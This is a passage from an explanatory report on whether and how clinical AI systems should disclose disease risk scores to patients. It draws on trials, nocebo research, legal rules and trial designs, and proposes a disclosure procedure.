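The volunteers also resembled those in the earlier trials. Erickson, Langlois and colleagues report in *Randomized study of methods for returning APOE and pTau-217 results* that 610 of the 681 people enrolled were white and 517 had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers excluded people with depression or other psychiatric conditions, and the volunteers were already interested in memory research. Even if none of the 439 people who used the platform had a breakdown, the true rate could be as high as 7 in 1,000.

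About six months after the APOE result, the trial offered people a second one, from the p-tau217 blood test. *Returning pTau‐217 results* (Erickson, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the materials the team developed to explain a negative, intermediate or positive result. Of the people who had used the platform for the first result, 79% learned the second, compared with 72% of those who had spoken to a clinician. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty. If it is real, it suggests that learning the first result without a clinician did not discourage people from learning the second, though it may only mean that a web page is more convenient than an appointment.

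Of the 571 people with a blood result, 127 were positive and 178 were intermediate. An intermediate result may be the hardest to explain without a clinician, because it gives the person no clear answer. The blood test is secondary in the published results, and the laboratory ran it on a research system, so the main findings apply to the gene test.

The trial provides less evidence about chatbots than readers might expect from its design. Only 64 people chose the chatbot for their APOE result, against 375 who chose the web page. The researchers' counts imply that 49 of those 64 returned for the blood result, and that 35 of the 49 switched to the web page. Of the 298 returning people who had used the web page, only 25 switched to the chatbot. Some may have wanted a change, but a much larger share of chatbot users switched. Because people chose for themselves, even a clear difference in distress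 between the two groups would have been hard to interpret.

A clinic at the University of Pennsylvania uses a chatbot in a more limited way. *Patient utilization of an educational chatbot to support APOE genotyping* (Wood, Azage and colleagues, 2025) describes a custom-built chatbot that teaches patients considering anti-amyloid antibody treatment about Alzheimer's disease and the APOE gene. Patients can ask it for a genetic counsellor at any point. In eSMARTER, only two people asked to speak to a counsellor, perhaps because the platform answered participants' questions, or because people who feel upset seldom ask for help.

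The volunteers had agreed to learn one particular result, knew roughly when it would come, and could read about it first. If those preparations kept distress low, a company that sent unrequested alerts would lose most of the benefit.

### When a chatbot explains the result

*Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI-generated text could itself change how people feel. Blease observes that placebo and nocebo effects depend on what patients expect, how competent and kind their clinician seems, and trust. Patients increasingly read about their health instead of hearing about it, and they often read more into online clinical notes than clinicians expect. If this text shapes patients' expectations, an AI system that writes it can strengthen placebo or nocebo effects.

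AI-generated text is produced quickly and is fluent and confident, which patients may take as a sign of competence, especially next to a doctor's hurried notes full of abbreviations. It can also sound warm. In one comparison that Blease cites, doctors who did not know who had written each answer rated ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions as far more empathetic than other doctors' replies. People also tend to treat a chatbot as though it had intentions and feelings, so its reassurance or pessimism may affect them as a person's would.

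Blease's argument about nocebo effects includes two conflicting ideas. People may find the text convincing, so a gloomy sentence or a confident mistake does more damage. They may also distrust AI, find its friendliness false or fear that it has made an error, and become anxious as a result. If the first idea is right, people who trust a chatbot most will suffer most from a bad score, and a warning like the one Zhou and colleagues tested could protect them, but if the second is right, the same warning could add to the worry. An experiment could test which is right by giving everyone the same bad score, randomly varying the warning and measuring distress.

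Blease says that direct evidence is lacking, and writes mainly about mental health care. Most of the research behind the argument measures how people rate a piece of text, and a high rating for empathy does not show that symptoms changed. In one study of emotional support that Blease describes, people felt better understood by messages an AI had written than by messages from other people, but the difference shrank once they learned who had written them. This suggests that an AI label can weaken a good effect. It may also weaken a harmful one, though the study did not test bad news.

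Trust in these systems also varies by race and ethnicity. In a 2024 American survey by the health policy organisation KFF, cited by Blease, 51% of Black adults and 44% of Hispanic adults said they trusted health advice from AI, compared with 29% of white adults. Blease sees this as an opportunity for patients from marginalised groups, who often get colder and more negative explanations from clinicians, because a chatbot doesn't see their skin colour or weight. But if trust makes a bad result more harmful, it could also put these patients at greater risk. In the REVEAL-SCAN trial, memory scores fell most after an amyloid result among Black participants, although there were very few of them.

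Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot also lets people keep asking questions. Someone with a worrying score can ask what it means, ask again in different words, and then ask about every ache. Each reply might calm them or keep their attention on the illness. Repeated questions can also bring conflicting answers, as the columnist who got an F from ChatGPT Health found. A clinician who hears the same question for the fifth time will usually notice that the patient is frightened. A chatbot may detect this too if its developers have trained it to, but this will differ between products.

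eSMARTER can't settle any of this, because its researchers prepared the explanations in advance for one gene and one blood test. Health assistants such as ChatGPT Health write a new answer each time, about whatever the person asks, using the person's own records. The case that they amplify the harm of a bad score is plausible, but it is an argument, and the same argument predicts that a well-designed assistant could reduce the harm.

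### Can better wording prevent some of the harm?

Researchers have tested several ways of giving people true but unwelcome information with less harm, mostly in experiments on the side effects of treatments. All of these methods could in principle be built into a chatbot's instructions.

One way to avoid nocebo effects is to name the benefits along with the risks. Zech, Schrödinger and Hansen (2022), in *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits*, measured the arm strength of 45 hospital patients who were waiting for surgery. Each patient stood with one arm stretched out to the side and pulled upwards against a strap as hard as possible. Before some of the pulls, the examiner read out a sentence about a catheter for pain relief. One version listed only the risks (infection, an allergic reaction and damage to blood vessels or nerves). The other also said that the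 patient would need fewer pills, move about more easily and perhaps go home sooner.

| Arm strength as a share of the patient's usual strength | At least three days before surgery | Evening before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing the risks only | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| After hearing the risks and the benefits | 95.6% | 98.3% |

Zech and colleagues report no significant fall in strength when the sentence included the benefits, but their averages and spreads suggest that the drop to 95.6% in the earlier test was too large to be due to chance. That drop was still about a quarter the size of the one after the risks alone. The fuller sentence helped most in patients who were highly suggestible and in those whose anxiety rose as the operation approached, so careful wording may be most helpful to the people who need it.

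Arm strength depends on effort, as running time did in the Stanford treadmill experiment, and the patients had just been told to let the sentence affect them. The same examiner read out the sentences and measured the strength, so the examiner knew which version each patient had heard. The effect is probably smaller for a patient who hears the risks in an ordinary consultation and goes home.

For a risk score, the equivalent would be "your risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 20%, and a statin would bring it down to about 15%". A chatbot can easily add the second half when a treatment exists. For raised amyloid in a healthy person there is much less to add, and an assistant trained to end with something hopeful might invent a benefit or exaggerate a weak one.

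A second method is to state the same risk in positive terms. Instead of saying that 20% of people get a side effect, a doctor can say that 80% do not. Blease suggests that an AI system could use the positive wording consistently because it doesn't get tired or run short of time. But Pan, Kinitz and colleagues (2019) note in *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* that experiments with this wording have had mixed results in reducing side effects.

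Giving the chance of avoiding harm instead of the chance of harm also has a drawback for risk scores that it does not have for side effects. A patient who hears that 80% of people avoid a side effect will probably take the drug, as the doctor wants, but one who hears that 80 in 100 people like them will not have a heart attack may decide not to take a statin. The wording that reduces worry could therefore also discourage treatment. Giving both numbers, 20 who will have a heart attack and 80 who won't, avoids choosing between the two wordings, but it takes longer to read and may weaken both effects.

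Pan and colleagues tested a third method, telling people about the nocebo effect itself. They recruited 44 people with weekly headaches for a supposed trial of a headache drug called Relacalmin. Everyone took a dummy pill after reading a leaflet that listed seven possible side effects. For 24 people, the leaflet also explained that expecting side effects can cause them and that people often blame a pill for everyday complaints. It gave the example of a patient who felt heat and burning before anyone had injected anything.

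Two minutes after taking the pill, 70.5% of all participants reported side effects. People who had read about the nocebo effect scored 3.3 points lower on a 60-point symptom scale than the others, a moderate difference. After four days, the two groups did not differ. The questionnaire asked only about symptoms that people blamed on the pill, so the explanation may have changed which symptoms they blamed on it rather than what they felt. Either change would be useful to someone who now takes every forgotten name as a sign that dementia is starting.

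Giving the same explanation with a heart risk score could be dangerous because some of the symptoms people notice will not be harmless, unlike those caused by a dummy pill. Someone with a real 20% risk who has learned that expectation can cause symptoms may dismiss chest pain as a nocebo effect and not call an ambulance.

Teaching people about the nocebo effect also changes what they want to know. In online experiments, adults who watched a six-minute video about it expected fewer side effects from an imagined painkiller and felt more able to control them. They also said they would seek less information about side effects in future and avoid it more. For a mild headache pill, the benefit might outweigh the loss, since most of the information they miss would not have changed what they did. But a woman who leaves her next mammogram score unopened because she has learned that health information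 can make her ill could miss a result that called for an MRI.

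## How should a clinical AI system decide what to disclose?

Careful wording matters only after someone has decided to tell a person their score. A doctor can make that decision one patient at a time, but the developers of an AI system have to write a rule in advance, and the system applies it to everyone, including kinds of patients they didn't anticipate.

Two invented patients make the possible rules easier to compare. Tom is 55 and has a 15% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, which a cholesterol-lowering drug would cut by about a quarter. Ruth is 68 with normal memory and has a 15% risk of dementia over the same period. No drug that targets the disease is approved for people without symptoms.

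### Six rules, two patients

Disclosing every risk score is appealing because nobody else decides what patients can cope with. It also means that a patient with a heart risk hears about it while he can still lower it. But other patients will receive scores they never asked for and can do little about, and the heart score may arrive among a dozen other alarms, most of which will come to nothing.

Disclosing scores only on request protects Ruth from surprises and still lets her find out. But Tom, who has more to gain from knowing his score, probably won't ask, because he feels well and may not know that the system has one for him.

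Disclosing only actionable scores seems to suit both Tom and Ruth, but that depends on what counts as action. *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn* (Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that tackling lifestyle-related risk factors could prevent up to 45% of dementia cases. That makes Ruth's score look actionable, but the advice on exercise and blood pressure is much the same for everyone her age, and most people who learn a score don't change their behaviour. A score is useful for treatment when it changes what someone should do, as Tom's does, because a doctor might not offer him the drug at 3%. Ruth may still want to act in ways that no doctor would prescribe, such as retiring early or choosing who will manage her money, and a rule that counts only medical treatment as action would exclude those choices.

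Disclosing through a clinician determines how a patient receives a score, so developers can combine it with any of the other rules. It is little trouble for Tom, who needs a prescription anyway. A clinician can see how Ruth takes the news, although a prepared web page worked about as well for the volunteers in the eSMARTER trial. But going through a clinician delays disclosure, and a busy clinician may never raise the subject.

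A health service can also use a score without telling the patient the number. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting The future of health* lists deciding whom to prioritise for screening among the hoped-for benefits of genomic prediction. Tom could get an early invitation to a heart check without seeing the 15%, though he might guess why.

Asking people beforehand what they want to know lets the system tailor disclosure to each person. However, people are poor at predicting what they will want, as suggested by the St. Louis volunteers who turned down a real offer. Tom might also refuse his heart score out of fear and so miss out on the drug.

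### The trade-off as a sum

To compare these rules, a developer could estimate the following for everyone the system scores:

net benefit = benefit from action + value of knowing for planning − harm from knowing − harm from others' responses

Each term includes only the difference that disclosure makes. Suppose 1,000 people have the same risk as Tom, so that 150 of them would have a heart attack within ten years without the drug. If all of them learn their score and 500 start the drug, which cuts their risk by a quarter, it prevents about 19 of the 75 heart attacks expected in that group. If 200 of those 500 would have taken the drug anyway, disclosure prevents only about 11.

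Disclosure would have to cause 19 extra heart attacks to cancel the full benefit. If the harm fell only on the 500 who don't take the drug, their risk would have to rise from 15% to nearly 19%. None of the experiments and trials so far suggests harm that large. Results in five of the six smoking trials pointed towards harm, and if the trials' combined estimate is right, disclosure would lower the quit rate from 9.7% to about 7.7%. If 250 of the 1,000 people smoke, five fewer would quit, which would add less than one heart attack even if quitting would have halved their risk.

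Reassuring people with low scores could cancel more of the benefit. Suppose the system scores 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are like Tom and 9,000 have a 4% risk. If reassurance made the 9,000 slightly careless and raised their risk to 4.2%, they would have 378 heart attacks instead of 360, and those 18 extra heart attacks would cancel nearly the whole benefit. The system could withhold low scores, but then anyone who knew the rule would take silence to mean a low score.

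Heart attacks are no use as a unit for Ruth's case, because disclosure prevents none. Years of healthy life can serve for both cases, if someone is willing to put values on very different things. The values below are invented:

- An averted heart attack is worth three healthy years.
- Planning is worth a week to each person who wants a dementia score, and nothing to anyone else.
- Lasting distress costs a tenth of a year. It affects 5% of people who wanted their score and 20% of people who did not.
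- Others' responses, such as needless tests or trouble with insurers, cost five healthy years per 1,000 people told.
- Of every 1,000 people, 900 want a heart score and 600 want a dementia score, but only 200 would ask for either one unprompted.

| Rule | Heart score: healthy years gained per 1,000 people | Dementia score: healthy years gained per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | +45 | −4 |
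| Disclose on request | +9 | +2 |
| Disclose only treatable risks | +45 | 0 |
| Ask beforehand | +42 | +6 |

The −4 for telling everyone their dementia risk would rise to zero if planning were worth ten days instead of a week. Asking beforehand does better than telling everyone by ten healthy years, however much planning is worth to the people who want the score, because the example assumes that people who decline would gain nothing from knowing. If they would each gain more than about nine days, telling everyone would do better. The choice between these two rules therefore depends largely on whether people who decline are good judges of their own interests.

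The best result comes from giving everyone their heart score and giving dementia scores only to people who say they want them. But this means 100 people receive a heart score they did not want. Telling them averts about two heart attacks and distresses 20 people, which counts as a gain in the calculation.

### The right to know and the right not to know

The autonomy argument for telling Ruth her dementia risk score shows only that she should be able to get it. People are plausibly entitled to run their own lives and need relevant information to do it, and Ruth's risk is relevant to when she retires and whom she trusts with her money. To justify sending the score unasked, we would also have to assume that she would want it, or that she would be wrong not to.

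The right not to know has the same starting point, because choosing to live without a forecast is also a way of running one's life. If Ruth doesn't look at her score today, she can still look next year, but she can't unlearn it once she has read it. This is a good reason not to volunteer a score for a condition that has no treatment. It is a weaker reason in Tom's case, because he loses protection with each year he waits.

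People can't refuse information they don't know exists, but asking whether they want it can reveal the result. If the system asks only high-risk people whether they want their dementia score, the question tells them they are at high risk. Developers can avoid this by having the system ask everyone before it computes any scores. *Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine* (Post, Badea and colleagues, 2022) similarly suggests considering a patient's preferences before predicting when they will die.

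The 100 people who decline a heart score are a harder case, because the expected benefits of telling them outweigh the harms, but telling them would violate their right not to know. The system could reduce some of this conflict by asking about the score and the treatment separately, since a person who doesn't want to see a percentage may still want to hear that a tablet would help. If people refuse both, respecting their refusal will lead to some deaths, and no experiment can show whether that is acceptable. The right not to know is also weaker when other people are in danger, as they would be if a pilot had a high risk of sudden collapse.

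One argument for an AI system withholding dementia risk scores is that disclosure harms some people and, because there is no treatment, has no benefit to outweigh that harm. This overlooks the benefit of being able to plan. The average harm in the trials was also small, although the volunteers had chosen to learn their risk. Gerards and colleagues consider the evidence on both sides insufficient.

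The score's uncertainty strengthens the case for not disclosing it. *Ethical Frameworks for Disclosure of Alzheimer Disease Biomarkers to Research Participants*, by the ethics team of a European prevention project, argues that there are good reasons not to actively disclose these results to cognitively unimpaired volunteers while their clinical validity remains limited. Post and colleagues give the example of brain-scan research that could predict Alzheimer's four years before symptoms with about 80% accuracy. Suppose such a scan is right about 80% of the people who will develop the disease and 80% of those who won't. Among 1,000 people with Ruth's level of risk, it would flag 120 who will develop it and 170 who won't, so nearly six in ten of the people given bad news would be frightened about a disease they won't develop.

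Critics of withholding risk scores call it paternalism. Doctors once thought it reasonable to shield patients from distressing news, and medicine has largely given up that view. A patient who discovers that a clinic hid something may also doubt everything else it tells them, although unwanted alarms can damage trust too. Withholding by an AI system could be worse, because the system would keep scores from thousands of patients for the same reason without knowing them as a doctor would. The objection is much weaker if the system never computed the score or if the patient asked not to hear it.

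Post and colleagues tried to weigh such considerations with Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", an eighteenth-century method that assesses the pleasure and pain an act produces on seven counts, such as how intense they are and how many people feel them. They applied it to telling someone that death is imminent, scoring each count from −1 to 1. Intensity got −0.9 and duration 0. The two counts that cover whether pain leads to more pain or to pleasure got a combined score of −1. Only the number of people affected got a positive score, because relatives grieve less when a death doesn't take them by surprise, and Post and colleagues let this outweigh all the other scores.

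For the patient alone, Post and colleagues' scores therefore weigh against telling. Their conclusion depends on relatives, and they concede that someone without close family would be a problem for it. They also insist that minimising the dying person's own suffering must take priority, which is hard to reconcile with letting the number of relatives decide. Their reasoning doesn't apply well to Ruth, because dementia usually develops slowly enough for her family to prepare after a diagnosis.

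### When a patient asks directly

Suppose Ruth types, "Do you know my risk of getting dementia?" If the system has an estimate but says it doesn't, she now believes something false and has less reason to ask anyone else. If it had not raised the subject, her beliefs would be the same as before, and she could still ask. The lie would also harm other users, because once people know that the system sometimes denies having a score, an honest "no" can't reassure them.

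The system can answer a patient truthfully without giving her the number straight away. It could say that it has an estimate, that the estimate is a probability, not a diagnosis, and that no drug yet exists for people without symptoms. It could then ask whether she wants the figure now, later or with her doctor. If she wants it now, the case for refusing is weak. If she seems to be in a crisis at two in the morning, the system could recommend waiting for her doctor, as long as it says openly that it is recommending a delay.

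The system's initial reply must not depend on the score. If it states a 2% risk immediately but uses a more serious tone and offers a counsellor when the risk is 40%, patients can tell that their risk is high before they hear the number. The safest design is for the system to give its explanation and offer a counsellor before it looks up the score. If it computes the risk of untreatable conditions only when someone asks, it can truthfully tell everyone, "I haven't estimated that, but I can."

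Refusing to answer may also fail to protect Ruth. *Updating the Information Blocking Rule*, an American College of Physicians ethics case by Bledsoe, Pandita and colleagues, describes an invented 23-year-old patient with a history of trauma who agrees to cervical screening after years of declining it. She sees an abnormal result in her online record before her doctor does, asks ChatGPT about the wording, assumes the worst and goes to an emergency room. Afterwards she doesn't want to book an appointment. Bledsoe and colleagues think the doctor should have agreed with her, when she had the test, how she would get the result. If Ruth's clinic refuses to answer, she can paste her records into a chatbot that has no information about her wishes and may give a worse estimate.

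### Professional advice on Alzheimer's tests

Expert groups still advise against testing people like Ruth outside research. The 2024 criteria, quoted on the Alzheimer's Association's *Diagnostic Criteria Guidelines* page, do so because there are no approved treatments for cognitively unimpaired people. *Using cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers to diagnose Alzheimer's disease*, a set of Australian expert recommendations, likewise advises against spinal-fluid tests for them. Gerards and colleagues describe a less strict set of American criteria, which allows spinal-fluid testing of people at increased risk of cognitive decline if the test fits the patient's goals and follows a full discussion of the possible results.

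According to MDedge's *Revised Criteria for Alzheimer's Diagnosis, Staging Released*, the 2024 group said its advice would change if drugs now in trials prevented cognitive decline and won approval for people without symptoms. That hasn't happened. *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, a trial of an amyloid-targeting antibody in about 3,000 people, is due to have its main results in November 2027, according to its registry entry. In August 2026 the FDA cleared a third blood test for Alzheimer's, for adults aged 40 and over with signs or symptoms of impairment (Alzheimer's Association, 2026).

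Experts also disagree about what to call a healthy person with a positive result. Under the 2024 criteria, such a person can count as having Alzheimer's disease. The International Working Group, a panel of dementia researchers, uses "at risk" instead. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, the group replied that most cognitively normal people with positive biomarkers will not develop symptoms soon, and called telling them they have the disease the most problematic consequence of a purely biological definition. A clinician told Being Patient, in *Should People Without Symptoms Get an Alzheimer's Blood Test?*, that some patients in this position are "terrified". A system that explains results has to choose a term, and the steelworkers' absences suggest that the choice could matter by itself.

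All this advice is about whether to order a test. A model like Delphi-2M can estimate disease risks from records a clinic already holds, so nobody orders a test and the doctor loses the usual occasion to discuss the pros and cons. For an AI system, the equivalent time for that discussion is just before it computes the score.

### American rules on releasing results

US law favours prompt disclosure. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a clinic that unreasonably withholds electronic health information may be engaging in "information blocking". A score that an AI system writes into the patient's record would probably count as such information. *The Rise and Withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes federal guidance that a general policy of delaying laboratory results so that a clinician can review them first is likely to break the rule.

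The exception for preventing harm is narrow. Bledsoe and colleagues explain that the clinician must believe in good faith that withholding the result will reduce a risk of substantial harm or a risk to someone's life or physical safety. The clinician must decide this separately for each patient and test, when ordering the test. A blanket delay, such as a system programmed to hold every high dementia score for three days, would not qualify. AMGA (2025), an association of American medical groups, asked the government to count emotional harm under the exception and to let clinicians delay sensitive results for up to 72 hours.

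Delays are legally safer when the patient asks for them. In 2024 the health department proposed an exception that would further protect delays for patients who want their results on their own timetable, but in December 2025 it moved to withdraw the proposal. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the department postponed its information-blocking decisions when it finalised a related rule in October. Existing guidance still allows clinics to honour such requests, but it lacks the force of regulation.

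Some states require a delay, and a clinic that follows such a law doesn't break the federal rule. Since September 2025, Texas has made clinics wait until the third day before electronically releasing results that may reveal a genetic marker, or scan and tissue reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer. An APOE result seems to fall under this law. A mammogram risk score might not, since it predicts cancer rather than detecting it.

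Patients seem to like getting test results quickly. Bledsoe and colleagues cite a survey at four academic medical centres in which most respondents preferred to get results through the online record, even before talking to a professional. But most test results are ordinary, and this preference may not extend to a dementia forecast.

According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), a privacy rule from November 2026 gives healthcare providers 15 days to answer a request for records and makes transfers to personal health apps free. If a clinic withholds a score in its own app, the patient's chatbot may soon read it in the transferred file. A clinic can avoid this only by not computing scores that the patient has declined.

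### European rights

European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which includes a risk score about a named patient. A European clinic that doesn't volunteer Ruth's score will therefore usually have to provide it if she asks. Because the right applies on request, it is compatible with a policy of not raising a score but never denying it. The ethics team of the European prevention project found that this right can conflict with guidance on returning research results, under which researchers may have good reasons not to offer the same data.

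The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine gives people in ratifying countries the right to know any information collected about their health, and requires doctors to respect the wishes of those who would rather not know. Several large countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, have not ratified it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives Europeans a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems, though its obligations are still phasing in. These rights would help Ruth more if an insurer used her score against her than if an app showed it to her, because showing her the score barely counts as a decision about her.

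### What the FDA regulates

In January 2026 the FDA revised two relevant guidance documents, one of which covers software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), American law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device, partly on condition that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption generally doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or software for patients, according to the CITI Program, a research-training organisation. An app that tells a patient he has a 15% risk of a heart attack is therefore probably a device, and its maker would need to meet the FDA's requirements.

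The other document covers low-risk wellness products, which the FDA mostly leaves alone. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to make claims about general wellness, not specific diseases. A company can therefore avoid regulation by replacing "15% risk of a heart attack" with a vague readiness score, which may worry people just as much.

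Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding and deals mainly with whether software is safe and accurate, so developers and clinicians still decide whether to tell a patient an accurate score. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that in October 2026 the health department dropped a requirement for certified record systems to provide "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works. Clinicians may therefore know less about the models they use.

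### A procedure

A workable procedure would tell people about treatable risks unless they object, and about untreatable ones only if they say yes.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the score is calibrated for people like this patient, and show nothing if it isn't. | Evidence, from comparing predicted with observed risk. How close is close enough is a judgment. |
| 2. For each disease, settle in advance whether a high score would change treatment. Review the list when new trials report. | Evidence, from drug trials. |
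| 3. Before computing anything, ask every patient what they want to know. Assume yes for treatable risks and no for untreatable ones if they don't answer. | Judgment. The two defaults reflect the sum above, which used invented values. |
| 4. Compute only the scores that the patient's answers allow. | Judgment, based on the right not to know. It also leaves the system with no secrets to keep. |
| 5. Just before showing an untreatable risk, ask again. | Evidence that many people change their minds, mostly from one group of volunteers. |
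| 6. Ask about current low mood, and offer a conversation with a person. | Mostly judgment. The reassuring trials took such precautions but didn't test leaving them out. |
| 7. Give the number together with what can be done about it, and combine alarms that share a cause. | Some evidence on wording, mainly from experiments on side effects and not on risk scores. |
| 8. With a low score, name the screening and habits that still matter. | Judgment. Nobody knows whether a reminder prevents complacency. |
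| 9. Check on the patient after a week and again after some months. | Judgment. Distress can last, but it is unclear how much a follow-up message helps. |
| 10. Answer direct questions truthfully, whatever the score. | Judgment about honesty, which no trial could overturn. |

Tom never answers when asked what he wants to know, so the system assumes he wants his heart score. He gets one message with his 15% risk, the roughly 11% risk he could expect with the drug, and a way to book an appointment. Ruth doesn't answer either, and the system doesn't compute her dementia score. When she asks about it a year later, after her sister's diagnosis, the system tells her it hasn't made an estimate, explains what an estimate could and couldn't show, and asks whether she wants one.

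## How could the effects of disclosure be tested?

Several steps in that procedure rest on judgment because nobody has compared them with the alternatives. To test the effects of disclosure, researchers would have to compare people who learned their score with similar people who did not. Most studies of medical AI instead compare predictions with outcomes.

### What an accuracy study leaves out

An accuracy study compares a model's predictions with what later happened to the same people. Usually either all of them saw their scores or none did, so the study can't measure the effect of disclosure. If 1,000 people were told they had a 20% risk of a heart attack and 220 had one, 20 of them because of the disclosure, an accuracy study would show only that the model's estimate was slightly low.

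Comparing a clinic before and after it starts using a model is not much better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that other policies may change at the same time, and that outcomes shift over time anyway. They think the best experiment is to randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes.

Trials that measure how AI medical devices affect patients' health are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. In 28 of those trials the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links in the FDA's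 own summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Most of the devices are radiology tools, not risk scores.

### False results, true results and late results

Researchers can learn how a very high score affects someone at low risk only by giving out false results at random, as Turnwald and colleagues did in their treadmill experiment. But the deception has to be short, and doctors and insurers never respond to the result. Researchers would also need to add a group that is told nothing, which Turnwald and colleagues left out.

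Researchers can compute everyone's true score and choose at random who is told theirs. If they randomize high scorers and low scorers separately, each comparison is between people with similar underlying risk. The difference in outcomes is then the nocebo-like harm (or benefit) of disclosure through all routes combined.

People in the group not told their scores may find out anyway, for example by giving their records to a chatbot. If a fifth of them do, the measured effect shrinks by about a fifth, and the trial needs over 50% more participants to detect it. Others may be annoyed at not getting a result, as some were in the first REVEAL trial.

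A delayed start, as in WeSHARE, reduces both problems because everyone gets the result eventually. But the comparison ends when the second half learn their results, so a trial with a one-year delay can't show a harm that takes five years to build up. Waiting for a result may also make people anxious. Those who already have theirs would then look calm by comparison, and the trial would underestimate the harm.

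### Telling the patient, the clinician, both or neither

None of these designs shows which route the harm took. In a two-by-two trial, researchers decide at random whether to tell each patient the risk score and, separately, whether to tell the patient's clinician. The invented figures below are the number of people per 100 who make an emergency hospital visit within a year.

| | Clinician not told | Clinician told |
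|---|---|---|
| Patient not told | 20 | 21 |
| Patient told | 23 | 28 |

Telling only the patient adds three visits, and telling only the clinician adds one. If the two effects simply added up, telling both would lead to 24 visits instead of 28. The extra four come from the combination, perhaps because a worried patient meets a doctor who already expects illness.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* shows that researchers can randomise patients and clinicians separately in ordinary care. The trial covered people whom an AI model gave at least a 10% chance of dying within 180 days. Researchers randomly assigned 66 clinical teams to receive weekly comparisons with their colleagues or not, and separately assigned patients to receive a short questionnaire or not, to prepare them for a conversation about their wishes. Clinicians recorded such a conversation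 for 11.2% of patients with neither intervention, 11.5% with either one alone and 14.1% with both. Every team already got reminders based on the model's score, so the trial tested these interventions and not disclosure.

The combination is the hardest part to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of telling the patient. The cancer trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the combination multiplied the rate of conversations by 1.8. The estimated multiplier was 1.55, with an interval from 1.00 to 2.40.

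Information also leaks between the groups, since a patient can tell the doctor the score, and a doctor who knows it may accidentally reveal it to the patient. Researchers should record who learned the score but still analyse people in the group they were assigned to, because those who seek out their score probably differ from those who don't.

Risk scores often come with an instruction to act, and the two may have different effects. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a trial that can separate these effects. It assigns 181 primary care practices to usual care, to a flag on patients at elevated risk, or to the flag plus alerts that make clinicians choose a course of action and justify it. If practices with only the flag do no better than those with usual care, the forecast by itself probably adds little.

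### Whole clinics, after a silent period

A doctor who sees scores for half of their patients may start treating the other half differently too. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole clinics. They can first run the model in a silent trial, which *Artificial intelligence in context* describes as connecting an AI system to the working systems of a hospital or clinic without affecting care. This lets them check the model on local patients and choose the threshold for a high score.

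A silent trial measures a model's accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, nearly all reporting AUC and similar measures, but no formal guidelines for running one. A silent trial would reveal more about the effects of disclosure if the model kept running unseen in comparison clinics after other clinics began disclosing its scores. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people with a 20% score have a heart attack in the silent clinics, and 220 in the disclosing clinics. A flaw in the model can't explain the difference, because the same model scored both groups.

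A trial in Indianapolis used this arrangement for dementia. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to look for early signs of dementia in the health records of 5,325 patients at nine clinics. They hid the results from clinicians at three clinics and showed them to clinicians at three others. The last three clinics also invited patients to answer a short questionnaire about memory and daily life.

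Within a year, 12.4% of patients in the comparison clinics had a new diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, compared with 10.3% where clinicians saw only the algorithm's results and 15.4% where patients also got the questionnaire. The algorithm alone didn't increase diagnoses (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.63 to 1.11). Only a fifth of patients completed the questionnaire where it was available, so it is unclear how it could have made so much difference. Boustani and colleagues counted diagnoses and tests but didn't measure distress, so we can't tell from the trial whether the extra diagnoses helped patients.

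Randomising clinics also costs statistical power, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. The number of patients has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. Boustani and colleagues had about 592 patients per clinic and put ρ below 0.01. At 0.01 the factor is 6.9, so their 5,325 patients would provide as much information as about 770 people randomised individually. Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients to each one.

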